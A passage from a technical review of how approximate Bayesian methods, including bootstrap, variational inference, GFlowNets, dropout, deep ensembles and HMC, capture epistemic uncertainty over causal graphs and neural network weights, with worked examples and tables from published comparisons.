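The bootstrap estimates edge probabilities without computing a posterior. The analyst draws records at random from the data set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and fits a single graph to it. After perhaps 100 repetitions, the share of fitted graphs that contain an edge serves as that edge's probability. These shares measure how sensitive the best-fitting graph is to the particular records, which is related to the posterior but not the same. For example, if no observational data can distinguish two graphs, they should keep their prior weights relative to each other, but the bootstrap gives one of them all of the pair's weight if the fitting program always breaks ties in the same way.

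Variational inference chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample and finds the member q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ q(Sₖ) · log(q(Sₖ) / p(Sₖ))

Each term in the divergence is weighted by q, so a structure that q omits contributes nothing directly. Omitting it increases the divergence only because its probability is redistributed among the remaining structures. If q drops structures with a combined probability ε and keeps the others in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − ε). For the rare structure with probability 0.02, this is about 0.02 nats, so a variational method could lose the entire between-structure variance of 7.84 while barely changing the quantity it minimises.

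Particle methods represent the posterior with a fixed number of graphs, called particles, often a few dozen. An algorithm moves the particles towards higher posterior probability while pushing them apart so they don't all end up in the same place. This helps them cover several groups of graphs, but 50 particles can't represent a posterior spread over thousands of graphs.

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) reports opposite errors in two approximation methods applied to measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. BCD Nets, a variational method, produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 draws, so any variance calculated from those draws would reflect only the difference between two graphs. The particle method DiBS produced diverse graphs, but many had very low posterior probability, and 1.5% contained a loop because DiBS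 discourages loops without forbidding them. DiBS also rarely returned more than one graph from the same Markov equivalence class, although the exact posterior in this test gives all members of a class the same probability.

### Building a graph edge by edge

Deleu and colleagues proposed a different sampler, DAG-GFlowNet, based on generative flow networks. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly either adds one or stops. A neural network gives the probability of each choice, and the program blocks any arrow that would create a loop. The goal of training is to make the probability of stopping at a graph G proportional to

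R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G)

the prior times the marginal likelihood, which is proportional to the posterior.

The network has to satisfy a "detailed-balance" condition for every step from a graph G to a graph G′ with one more arrow:

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

Here P(G′ | G) is the probability of adding that arrow, and P_B(G | G′) is a fixed probability of removing it, usually one divided by the number of arrows in G′. P_B corrects for the k! different orders in which a program can build a graph with k arrows. Without this correction, the program would produce graphs with many arrows too often.

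To see why the condition works, define F(G) = R(G) / P(stop | G). The condition then becomes

F(G) · P(G′ | G) = F(G′) · P_B(G | G′)

For a given G′, the reverse probabilities sum to 1 over all the graphs G that could have come just before it, so summing both sides over those graphs shows that the total flow into G′ is F(G′). If F₀ is the flow at the empty graph, the program reaches G′ with probability F(G′)/F₀. It reaches G′ and stops there with probability F(G′) · P(stop | G′)/F₀, which is R(G′)/F₀, as required.

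With two variables there are three graphs. Suppose R is 1 for the graph with no arrow and 2 for each of the two graphs with an arrow. The exact posterior is then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting from the empty graph, the trained network should stop with probability 0.2 and add each arrow with probability 0.4. Once it has added an arrow it must stop, because a second arrow would make a loop. Both sides of the condition are then 0.4 for either arrow.

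Training minimises the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the condition. The condition contains only the ratio R(G′)/R(G), so it doesn't require the sum over all graphs. That ratio takes little computation, since adding an arrow into one variable changes only that variable's contribution to the score.

The trained network builds each graph starting from the empty graph, so the draws are independent, unlike successive steps of a Markov chain. However, if the network is imperfectly trained, drawing more graphs does not correct the errors in the distribution it samples from, whereas running a Markov chain longer brings it closer to the exact posterior.

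### Tests against the exact posterior

Deleu and colleagues generated 100 records from each of 20 random five-variable networks and computed the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs. Its edge and path probabilities correlated strongly with those of the approximation. Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2024), also measures the distance between the whole distributions. For five variables, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0005. By the standard inequality d ≤ √(2 · divergence), the total variation distance d is at most about 0.03, so the between-structure variance of any prediction would be within about 0.03 · R² of the exact value. This is a strong result, but it does not rule out an omission like the one that removed 7.84.

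Accuracy depended heavily on how the network was trained. Deleu also trained the same kind of edge-by-edge sampler with a variational objective, using only graphs that the sampler itself produced. The divergence was 0.31, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.3. A flow-network objective with the same restriction did almost as badly, at 0.28, but its divergence fell to 0.0005 when training also included graphs from random moves. The flow-network objective's advantage seems to come mainly from exploring graphs that the current sampler would rarely produce. Adding random moves raised the variational objective's divergence to 0.66. With random moves, the variational objective needs importance weights to correct for the graphs' different origin.

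Deleu also compared several methods that estimate graphs and parameters together, again on 20 data sets of 100 records and five variables. The table shows the root-mean-square error of their edge probabilities and the correlation with the exact probabilities. VBG combines a flow network for the graph with variational inference for the parameters, while JSP-GFN uses one flow network for both.

| Method | Typical error | Correlation |
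|---|---|---|
| Markov chain over graphs and parameters, two versions | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| DiBS (particles) | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Bootstrap, two versions | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| VBG | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| JSP-GFN | 0.02 | 0.998 |

The error in any single edge probability can't exceed the total variation distance d, so d averages at least 0.2 for every method except JSP-GFN. The Markov chains tested had to propose parameters along with each new graph, and a good graph with badly chosen parameters will usually be rejected. Their poor result therefore does not extend to chains that use the exact marginal likelihood. Deleu also helped develop both flow-network methods, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

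Good results on five variables may not carry over to harder problems. Deleu and colleagues found DAG-GFlowNet harder to train on large data sets, where the posterior is sharply peaked and a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously. On 20 variables, Deleu could only check whether the probabilities of the sampled graphs rose in line with their scores. They did, approximately, but Deleu acknowledges that this check tests the approximation only around the graphs that the sampler has found.

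### The same edge probabilities can give different variances

Most tests of these methods check edge probabilities, but even perfect edge probabilities do not determine the epistemic term. Suppose fertiliser may raise the nitrogen in a crop's leaves, and leaf nitrogen may raise yield. Each edge has a probability of one half. Fertiliser raises yield by 4 units if both edges exist, and otherwise has no effect.

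| Posterior over the two arrows | Probability of an effect | Variance of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both exist or neither does | 0.50 | 4 |
| The arrows are independent | 0.25 | 3 |
| Exactly one exists | 0 | 0 |

All three posteriors have identical edge probabilities. The total variation distance between the first and last is 1, the maximum, because no graph has positive probability under both. An approximation that treats edges as independent would give a variance of 3 for each posterior.

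*SVI-DAG*, a variational method described by Zinage (2026), represents dependence between edges with a normalizing flow, a flexible transformation of a simple distribution, and the ordering of the variables with particles. In a test with 20 variables, removing the flow raised the squared error of the edge probabilities only from 0.077 to 0.078. Zinage points out that this score and two other common ones depend only on the probabilities of individual edges, so they do not measure whether the edges occur in the right combinations.

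The flow did make a difference in a separate test with ten variables. On average, 6% of the graphs in the true Markov equivalence class received some probability with the flow, compared with none without it. Zinage treats this as decisive evidence for the flow, but the other 94% of these equally good graphs still received no probability.

Another of Zinage's results suggests a substantial error with only two variables. The data were 1,000 records from a nonlinear relationship, and the prior strongly favoured the wrong direction. The method gave 86% of the probability to the graph with no arrow. Unless the relationship was very weak, 1,000 records should have ruled that graph out despite the prior, so the error probably comes from the approximation.

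### When the exact posterior gets a worse score

The exact posterior is infeasible to compute beyond about six variables, so researchers usually generate data from a known graph and score each method by how well it recovers that graph. In *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery*, Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested whether better approximations get better scores. They applied five methods to networks of five variables, with 20 data sets and three random starts for each, and calculated eight standard metrics. They also measured how far each method's graphs were from the exact posterior.

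With only five records, the exact posterior scored significantly worse than some of the approximations, because the metrics compare a whole distribution with one true graph. One of them, the expected structural Hamming distance, is the average number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a sampled graph into the true one. If two graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow and the data cannot distinguish them, an exact posterior with equal priors gives each a weight of 0.5 and scores 0.5. An approximation that happens to give the true graph a weight of 0.75 gets a better score, 0.25, but only by luck. Deleu notes that a method that always returned the true graph would have a perfect score of 0 and no epistemic uncertainty.

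Ranking the methods by the metrics also gave a different order from ranking them by distance to the exact posterior. The graph-based metrics had little or no correlation with that distance when there were five or ten records, but the correlation was much better with 100, especially when the data could identify the direction of every arrow. The metrics are therefore least reliable when the posterior is spread over many graphs, which is also when averaging over graphs matters most.

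None of the five methods matched the exact posterior. DiBS gave distributions that were far too concentrated, though part of the mismatch may come from a different prior, since only DiBS used prior information about how the graphs had been generated. On some data sets with few records, that prior was so strong that DiBS returned a graph with no arrows.

These findings change how to read some earlier comparisons. On the protein data, the seven methods that Deleu and colleagues tested had expected distances from a published reference graph ranging from 18.1 for BCD Nets to 23.3 for DiBS. The reference graph has 17 arrows, so an empty graph would score 17 and beat all seven. In a second comparison, which included experimental data, Deleu and colleagues treated the exact posterior's score as an upper limit for any approximation. The five-variable results show that an approximation can score higher,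 although in this second comparison the exact edge probabilities did score best, at 0.82, compared with 0.70 for DAG-GFlowNet.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues recommend judging methods by a later task, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or choosing the next experiment. On small graphs, a more direct test for the epistemic term is to compare the between-structure variance of a predicted effect under the exact and approximate posteriors. The comparisons described here measure distances, edges and likelihoods, and the fertiliser example shows that two of these can look very good or very bad without determining that variance.

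### Decisions when the causal direction is uncertain

How much an inaccurate posterior matters also depends on the decision. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) studies the smallest case, in which either X causes Y or Y causes X. For example, people who attend a job training programme may find work more often because the training helps, or because people with good prospects are more likely to enrol. Expanding the programme would raise employment only if the training helps.

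Kaptein compared two strategies. Model selection picks the more probable direction and acts as if it were certain. Model averaging minimises the expected loss over both directions. The loss from an action of size a is

½ · (E − a)² + λ · a²

where E is the true effect of X on Y and λ sets the cost of acting. If X causes Y, the best action is E/(1 + 2λ), and if Y causes X it is 0. When P is the probability that X causes Y, model averaging chooses P · E/(1 + 2λ).

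Kaptein used data with curved relationships or uneven noise, because the methods can detect causal direction in such data. Across 6,400 simulations, averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103. The reduction was 0.144 when the direction came from a method based on additive noise and 0.062 when it came from a simpler regression method. It was larger for small samples, which leave the direction more uncertain.

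For this loss function, the expected benefit of averaging has a simple form. If P is at least one half and is correct, the benefit is

(1 − P)² · E² / (2(1 + 2λ))

With E = 2 and λ = 0.1, the benefit from averaging is 0.27 when P is 0.6 but only 0.017 when P is 0.9. The between-structure variance, P(1 − P) · E², falls much less, from 0.96 to 0.36. Averaging can therefore bring almost no benefit even when the epistemic term is sizeable.

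Kaptein's probabilities were the shares of 100 bootstrap samples that favoured each direction, not posteriors, and Kaptein warns that selection can outperform averaging if such probabilities are badly calibrated. Under the loss function, acting on an estimate Q instead of the correct P adds (Q − P)² · E² / (2(1 + 2λ)) to the expected loss. Selection amounts to rounding Q to 0 or 1, so averaging is better whenever Q is closer to P than the rounded value is. For example, averaging is better if P is 0.6 and the bootstrap gives 0.8, but selection is better if P is 0.9 and the bootstrap gives 0.6, because the rounded value of 1 is closer to 0.9.

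Kaptein also gives an example meant to show that averaging can fail even without calibration errors, but it shows a failure of averaging actions, not of averaging over structures. The loss is large unless the action has an effect above some threshold, and the two directions imply effects of opposite sign. The average of the two recommended actions is therefore roughly zero, which incurs the large loss under both graphs. Kaptein's own rule minimises the expected loss, so it would reject such an action. Averaging actions gives the same result as this rule for the quadratic loss in the simulations, but with a threshold the analyst has to compute the expected loss of each action under the whole posterior before choosing.

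## Does disagreement among neural networks match the posterior variance?

A neural network's weights vary continuously and may number in the millions, so a computer can't list every setting of them as it can list every causal graph on five variables. Researchers therefore check the variance from approximate methods against an exact formula in very small models. In larger ones, they check it against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that takes a lot of computation but converges to the exact posterior. Almost all of this work fixes the architecture, so it concerns the within-structure variance.

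### Variational inference with independent weights

Mean-field variational inference, the most common variational method for neural networks, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. The weights are often strongly correlated in the exact posterior, because data can determine a combination of weights much better than each weight alone.

Take a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Variational inference minimises the divergence KL(q‖p). If the posterior is normal and Λ is the inverse of its covariance matrix, the part of the divergence that depends on the fitted variances v₁ and v₂ is

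½ · Σᵢ (Λᵢᵢ · vᵢ − log vᵢ)

which is smallest at vᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ. This is the variance that one weight would have if the other were known, here 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The fitted variance of any prediction then follows by adding up independent weights.

| Correlation of the weights | Input (x₁, x₂) | Exact variance | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |
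| −0.9 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| −0.9 | (1, −1) | 3.8 | 0.38 |

Mean-field inference is overconfident about individual weights, but its variance for a prediction can be too small or too large. When two weights have a correlation of 0.9, the exact predictive variance is 19 times as large at (1, 1) as at (1, −1), while the fitted variance is the same at both. For a positive correlation ρ, the fitted variance is 1 − ρ times the exact one at (1, 1) and 1 + ρ times at (1, −1). With two weights, the fitted variance can therefore be at most double the exact variance but can understate it without limit.

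Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a related failure affects networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let p and q be two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and let r be a point on that line closer to the origin than either. For any mean-field normal distribution over the weights, the network's output f satisfies

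Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

If the training data form two clusters, around p and q, and the variance is 0.01 at each of these points, the variance at the point r between them cannot exceed 0.02, however wide the gap. Monte Carlo dropout has a tighter limit if it drops only hidden units, not inputs. Its variance is then a convex function of the input, so anywhere between p and q it is at most the larger of the variances at p and q, here 0.01.

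The dropout result follows from a short calculation. The first-layer weights are fixed, so the output is a sum of hidden-unit values hᵢ(x), each multiplied by an independent random weight wᵢ, plus a constant b. Its variance is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) · hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each hᵢ(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so a sum of such curves cannot be higher between two points than at both of them. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, and the negative ones could cancel the variance at the data while leaving it large in the gap. The mean-field proof needs a further step because its first-layer weights are random too.

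Foong and colleagues then checked whether the exact posterior has the missing uncertainty. Using a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data, they compared HMC with a Gaussian process that describes the same kind of network at infinite width. The two gave almost indistinguishable results, with much larger variance in the gap between the clusters than at the data. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no more variance in the gap than at the data. A better optimiser or prior would not fix this, because the limits hold for every distribution in either family of approximations.

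### Does depth remove the problem?

The theorem no longer applies when the network has a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can reproduce any continuous mean and variance functions, using either mean-field weights or dropout. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) extended the mean-field result, under mild conditions, from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at an input. They argue that treating the weights as independent is a severe restriction only in shallow networks.

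Depth helps because successive layers multiply their weights. Suppose the two weights in the linear example are products, w₁ = a·u and w₂ = a·v, where a, u and v are independent. If a has mean 0 and variance 0.9, and u and v each have mean 1 and variance 1/9, then w₁ and w₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The prediction at (1, 1) again has its full variance of 3.8, even though the deeper model's weights are independent of each other.

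The two groups agree on what deep mean-field networks can represent but disagree about what training finds. Foong and colleagues report that variational inference in deeper networks can still leave too little uncertainty between clusters, even though a better solution exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that variational inference will find the right distribution, so they turn to experiments. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 parameters and fitted two normal distributions to the samples around one peak of the posterior, one with correlations and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but barely affected it in deep ones.

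That experiment measured distances between distributions of weights, not the variance of predictions, and it left out any other peaks. Farquhar and colleagues also cite results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where methods with and without correlations were about equally accurate. They call the remaining differences marginal, but one large network had a calibration error of 0.046 without correlations and 0.020 with them. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Depth therefore probably makes the independence assumption less harmful, but Foong and colleagues' evidence bears more directly on the epistemic term.

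### Why dropout variance may ignore the sample size

Monte Carlo dropout has a different weakness, which a model with one weight is enough to show. Let y = wx + noise, with a noise variance of 1 and inputs that are all 1 or −1. With a flat prior, the exact posterior variance of a prediction at x = 1 is 1/n after n records. Dropout with rate p sets the weight to zero with probability p, so the expected squared error on a record is

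p · y² + (1 − p) · (y − wx)²

The first term doesn't depend on w, so training gives the ordinary least-squares estimate ŵ. Repeated predictions are then ŵx with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, and their variance is

p(1 − p) · ŵ² · x²

This formula includes neither the sample size nor the noise variance. If ŵ is 2 and the dropout rate is 0.1, the dropout variance is 0.36 whether there are ten records or a thousand, while the exact posterior variances are 0.1 and 0.001. If ŵ is 0, the dropout variance is zero even after two records. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero when data are scarce, makes the mismatch slightly worse, because the dropout variance then rises towards 0.36 as records accumulate.

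Widening the model changes the size of the variance, but the variance still doesn't depend on the number of records, n. Suppose the model has 100 copies of the input, each with its own weight and each dropped independently. At the same dropout rate, the variance is about 0.0044 for every n, which is far too small to match the posterior variance with ten records and too large with a thousand.

Kendall and Gal's dropout estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell when they trained on more images. This can happen because a nonlinear network can learn weights that make its output less sensitive to missing units. But the method doesn't ensure that the estimates fall by the same amount as the posterior variance.

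The usual reply is that the dropout rate should be learned. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) repeats the underlying objection that a credible approximation to the posterior should be informed by the training data, but dropout rates are generally not tuned on that data. Concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall published in 2017, adjusts the rate during training. In the one-weight model, a rate of about 0.026 would give the right variance for ten records, and about 0.00025 would for a thousand.

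However, the standard variational objective does not choose those rates. Setting the weight to zero lowers the log-likelihood of ten records by nŵ²/2 = 20 nats, and only the entropy of the on-off choice favours doing so. With a broad prior, the best rate is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, and the variance is about 0.000000008 instead of 0.1. Learning the rate makes the variance respond to the data, but here it turns an overestimate into a much more extreme underestimate. A weight that can only be 0 or 2 poorly approximates one that could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6. Networks with many units can form richer combinations, so their errors need not be so extreme, but *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) cites two papers that found dropout's approximation to the posterior can be very poor.

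### When a deep ensemble samples the posterior

In the one-weight model, every member of an ordinary deep ensemble reaches the same least-squares estimate from any starting point, so the variance across members is zero at every sample size. An ensemble samples the posterior only if its training makes the members vary as much as the posterior does.

For linear models with normal noise there is an exact recipe. Each member draws its own anchor w₀ from the prior and adds its own random noise ε to the outcomes, then minimises

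Σ (y + ε − wx)² / σ² + (w − w₀)² / τ²

where σ² is the noise variance and τ² the prior variance. With ten records and both variances equal to 1, the exact posterior variance is 1/11, or 0.0909. The random anchors contribute 0.0083 to the variance between members and the noisy outcomes contribute 0.0826, which add up to exactly the right figure.

Pearce, Zaki and Neely (2018), in *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles*, adapted this to neural networks by randomising only the anchors, because noisy outcomes cause complications in nonlinear models. To compensate in a linear model, the anchors would need a wider spread than the prior, with covariance

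Σ_prior + Σ_prior² · Σ_like⁻¹

where Σ_like is the covariance that the data alone would give the weights. Pearce and colleagues argue that the second term tends to zero in very wide networks, so that drawing anchors from the prior is enough.

The entries of that matrix shrink as the network widens, but their number grows, and their combined effect on a prediction can stay the same. Suppose we replace the single weight with H weights that all multiply the same input, each with prior variance 1/H. The anchored ensemble's variance for the prediction is 0.0083 for every H, one eleventh of the posterior variance. Anchoring alone is exact for linear models with noiseless outcomes but understates the variance where noise is important.

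Pearce and colleagues' experiments were more favourable than this calculation suggests. On a small regression problem, ten anchored networks captured the uncertainty between data points much better than variational inference or dropout, and tended to overstate the variance compared with HMC. On benchmark data, ensembles of five anchored networks had clearly better predictive scores than ordinary ensembles on the three data sets with almost no noise, but no better scores on the three noisiest. This pattern is consistent with the missing noise term, but it could also result from their method's assumption that the noise level is the same at every input.

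### Initialisation noise and collapse

Practitioners rarely anchor their ensembles, and Young analysed what disagreement measures when they don't. The first theorem covers a linear model with more weights than records and noiseless outcomes, so many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Each member starts from weights drawn with variance α² and follows gradient descent to a perfect fit. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, and leaves the starting values in place in all the others. If P·x is the part of an input x that lies in those other directions,

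ensemble variance = α² · ‖P·x‖²

exact posterior variance = τ² · ‖P·x‖²

The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct variance. If the members start with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the ensemble has a hundredth of the correct variance. In Young's simulation with 60 weights and 20 records, ensembles of 256 members matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%, and had the correct variance only when the starting scale equaled the prior's.

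Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic term is too strong in this linear case, because the factor is the same for every input. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the posterior does, and rescaling by a single constant would correct the disagreement. This is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network, where training can change the weights in more complicated ways.

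The other theorem concerns predictors trained on many data sets drawn from a prior, so that they learn to make a Bayesian forecast directly. In the earlier example, the labels at X = 1 match the hidden bit J 90% of the time, and the true epistemic term is 0.531 bits. A posterior sample would contain some networks that predict a label of 1 with probability 0.9 and others that predict it with probability 0.1. But each trained predictor minimises its expected loss by predicting 0.5, so good training drives them all to that answer.

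Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.531 bits. The averaged forecast was still right, but the ensembles split its uncertainty incorrectly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. This collapse in disagreement depends on training across many simulated data sets. A standard deep ensemble is trained on one data set, so it is closer to the case in which the networks' starting values persist.

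### Are ensembles Bayesian after all?

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) takes a much more favourable view of ensembles. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data by choosing the one that makes the observed data most probable. The paper shows that if the prior can be any distribution, the chosen prior puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. These settings all fit the data equally well, so applying Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. An ensemble whose members all maximise the likelihood is therefore an exact Bayesian average under such a prior.

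This gives ensembles a formal justification, but it does not show that their variance is correct. Any distribution over the maximisers satisfies the theorem, including one that puts all its probability on a single network, which makes the epistemic term zero. In the one-weight model there is only one maximiser, so the prior learned from ten records treats the weight as known. If an analyst stated a prior beforehand, the ensemble can still be far from the exact posterior under that prior.

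### The HMC comparison of 2021

For larger networks, the historical reference is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), in which Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 TPU devices, Google's processors for machine learning. HMC treats the weights as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random push, follows the slope of the log posterior for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the error from taking finite steps. Haußmann and colleagues explain that this lets the sampler reach distant but still probable weights, but requires many gradient calculations over the full data set.

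The main test used a 20-layer network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each posterior sample took 70,248 steps. Three chains produced a total of 720 usable samples, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with methods that need less computation, using two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rate the same category most probable. Total variation is the total variation distance between the two methods' class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0 is a perfect match. The stochastic-gradient samplers in the table add random noise to ordinary training steps and keep the weights they visit, but omit HMC's accept-or-reject correction. The corrupted images are test photographs with blur, noise and similar damage.

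| Method compared with HMC | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
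| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

The first row is a practical minimum, since even separate HMC chains differ by 0.074. Measured against that minimum, the deep ensemble closes about two thirds of the gap between a single network and HMC on the clean images, and variational inference closes a little under half. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble does better than two of the stochastic-gradient samplers on total variation for clean images, but in their table it does slightly worse than both. It is clearer that the ensemble, which many researchers had considered non-Bayesian, came closer to the posterior's predictions than variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation.

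These measures compare averaged predictions, which do not determine the epistemic term. An ensemble split evenly between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a category has an epistemic variance of 0.16, while one whose members all give 0.5 has none. Their averaged predictions are the same, so the total variation between them is zero.

The two ensembles differ when they predict two outcomes at once, such as the labels that two random people would give the same drawing. In the first ensemble, the probability that both labels fall in the category is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and in the second it is 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is exactly the epistemic variance of the first ensemble. Osband and colleagues recommend judging methods by such joint predictions. When they added a small extra network, the "epinet", to an ImageNet classifier, its predictions of single labels barely improved, but its joint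 predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. Scores for single outcomes can therefore miss a large change in how a method represents uncertainty.

The HMC reference may itself be inaccurate. Izmailov and colleagues found that the variance within each chain was close to the variance of the pooled chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. But some individual weights differed greatly between chains, so the chains had not explored the same regions of weight space. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) notes that later researchers questioned whether the chains covered the full posterior. If the chains missed a region with different predictions, the reference variance is too small.

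A closer match to the posterior did not always give better predictions. HMC was more accurate than the deep ensemble on clean images (89.6% against 88.5%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%). A method may do well on corrupted images because it departs from the posterior, so high accuracy on them is poor evidence that the method's variance is right.

### Comparisons since 2025

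By the law of total variance, the full within-structure variance is the variance between the peaks of the posterior plus the average variance around them. An ordinary ensemble measures only the first part, even if it finds every peak. Jordahn and colleagues tested whether adding the second part helps. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of data set and architecture, and used several approximate methods to replace each ensemble member with a distribution centred on or near it.

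The extra spread helped single networks, but the advantage disappeared as ensembles grew. When Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by the probability they gave to held-out outcomes, ordinary training had the worst average rank for single networks (4.6) and the best for ensembles of 20 (2.2). Ensembles with the extra spread did slightly better on unfamiliar data but often did worse on familiar data. The study did not use HMC as a reference, so it does not show which variance is closer to the posterior. The approximations around each peak may be inaccurate, or a more faithful variance may not improve these scores.

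*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports no benefit in its example from combining ten HMC runs with different starting points, whether the runs were weighted equally or by stacking. Izmailov and colleagues had likewise found that, for a fixed amount of computing, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. In the 2025 paper, the weighting did matter for mean-field inference, where stacking beat equal weights on one of the two tasks.

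In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also say that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from HMC. Both statements can be true because a method can give useful warnings without closely matching a particular posterior. An engineer who needs to flag strange inputs may care only about the warnings. Someone who uses the epistemic variance in a calculation, such as the value of a new experiment, also needs the method to match the posterior.

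### What different architectures add

A perfect sampler run on one architecture would still omit the between-structure variance. In the running example, exact inference within structure A gives an epistemic term of 0.5, whereas the full term is 4.13. Izmailov and colleagues' results suggest that this omission could be serious for networks. They found that the form of the weight prior had only a minor effect on performance, and judged the choice of architecture far more important.

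In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) trained five randomly chosen architectures on CIFAR-10, each from 20 different starting points. When they plotted the networks by the similarity of their predictions, networks with the same architecture clustered together. Changing the starting point alone therefore covered only part of the range of predictions that the five architectures produced.

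They also compared two ensembles of 30 networks, one with a single architecture and one with many. They measured disagreement as the average share of images on which two members differ, divided by the members' average error rate. It was 76.7% for the single-architecture ensemble and 94.6% for the mixed one. In another test, a mixed ensemble outperformed an ensemble built from the best of 15,625 architectures, even though the mixed ensemble's members were weaker on average.

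The extra disagreement does not estimate between-structure variance, because the members are not weighted by posterior probability. Zaidi and colleagues first train a pool of candidates. They then build the ensemble by repeatedly adding the candidate that most reduces its error on validation data, and finally weight all members equally. A network can enter because its mistakes offset those of the networks already chosen, even if its architecture is improbable given the data. This selection suits prediction, but it makes the variance among the chosen members depend on the selection rule.

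Premchandar, Jantre and colleagues (2022) come closer to a joint posterior in *Unified Probabilistic Neural Architecture and Weight Ensembling Improves Model Robustness*. Their method, UraeNAS, learns a probability distribution over architectures and samples the weights with a stochastic-gradient sampler. They tested each source of variation separately on CIFAR-10, with ten members per ensemble. The last two columns show average negative log-likelihoods (lower is better).

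| What varies between members | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss | Log-loss, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one network) | 94.36% | 0.040 | 0.280 | 1.608 |
| Weights only | 94.37% | 0.029 | 0.247 | 1.178 |
| Architecture only | 95.09% | 0.025 | 0.301 | 1.111 |
| Both | 95.22% | 0.023 | 0.230 | 1.110 |

Varying both the weights and the architecture gave the best result on every measure, although some margins are tiny and the table has no error bars. Architecture seems to contribute something that the weights do not, since varying it as well improved accuracy and calibration on clean images. On corrupted images, varying the weights as well as the architecture barely changed the log-loss. The two sources overlap, so the gain from varying both is smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

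Premchandar and colleagues say that their method captures the full epistemic uncertainty, and they write down Bayes' rule for architectures and weights together, but their training procedure does not follow that rule for the architectures. It adjusts the distribution over architectures to reduce the average loss on validation data, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference distribution that treats all the candidate building blocks alike. Without the penalty, the average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the architecture with the lowest loss. In the running example, if structure A had the lowest validation loss, its weight would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the between-structure variance would fall from 3.64 to zero. The spread that remains in practice therefore depends on the penalty's strength and on when training stops, whereas posterior weights would depend on each architecture's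 prior probability and marginal likelihood.

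## What happens when none of the candidate structures is right?

Even an exact posterior divides its probability only among the structures on the analyst's list. Enough data will usually identify the true process if it is on the list. When it is not, which statisticians call misspecification, the candidates' probabilities still add up to one, leaving none for the possibility that every candidate is wrong.

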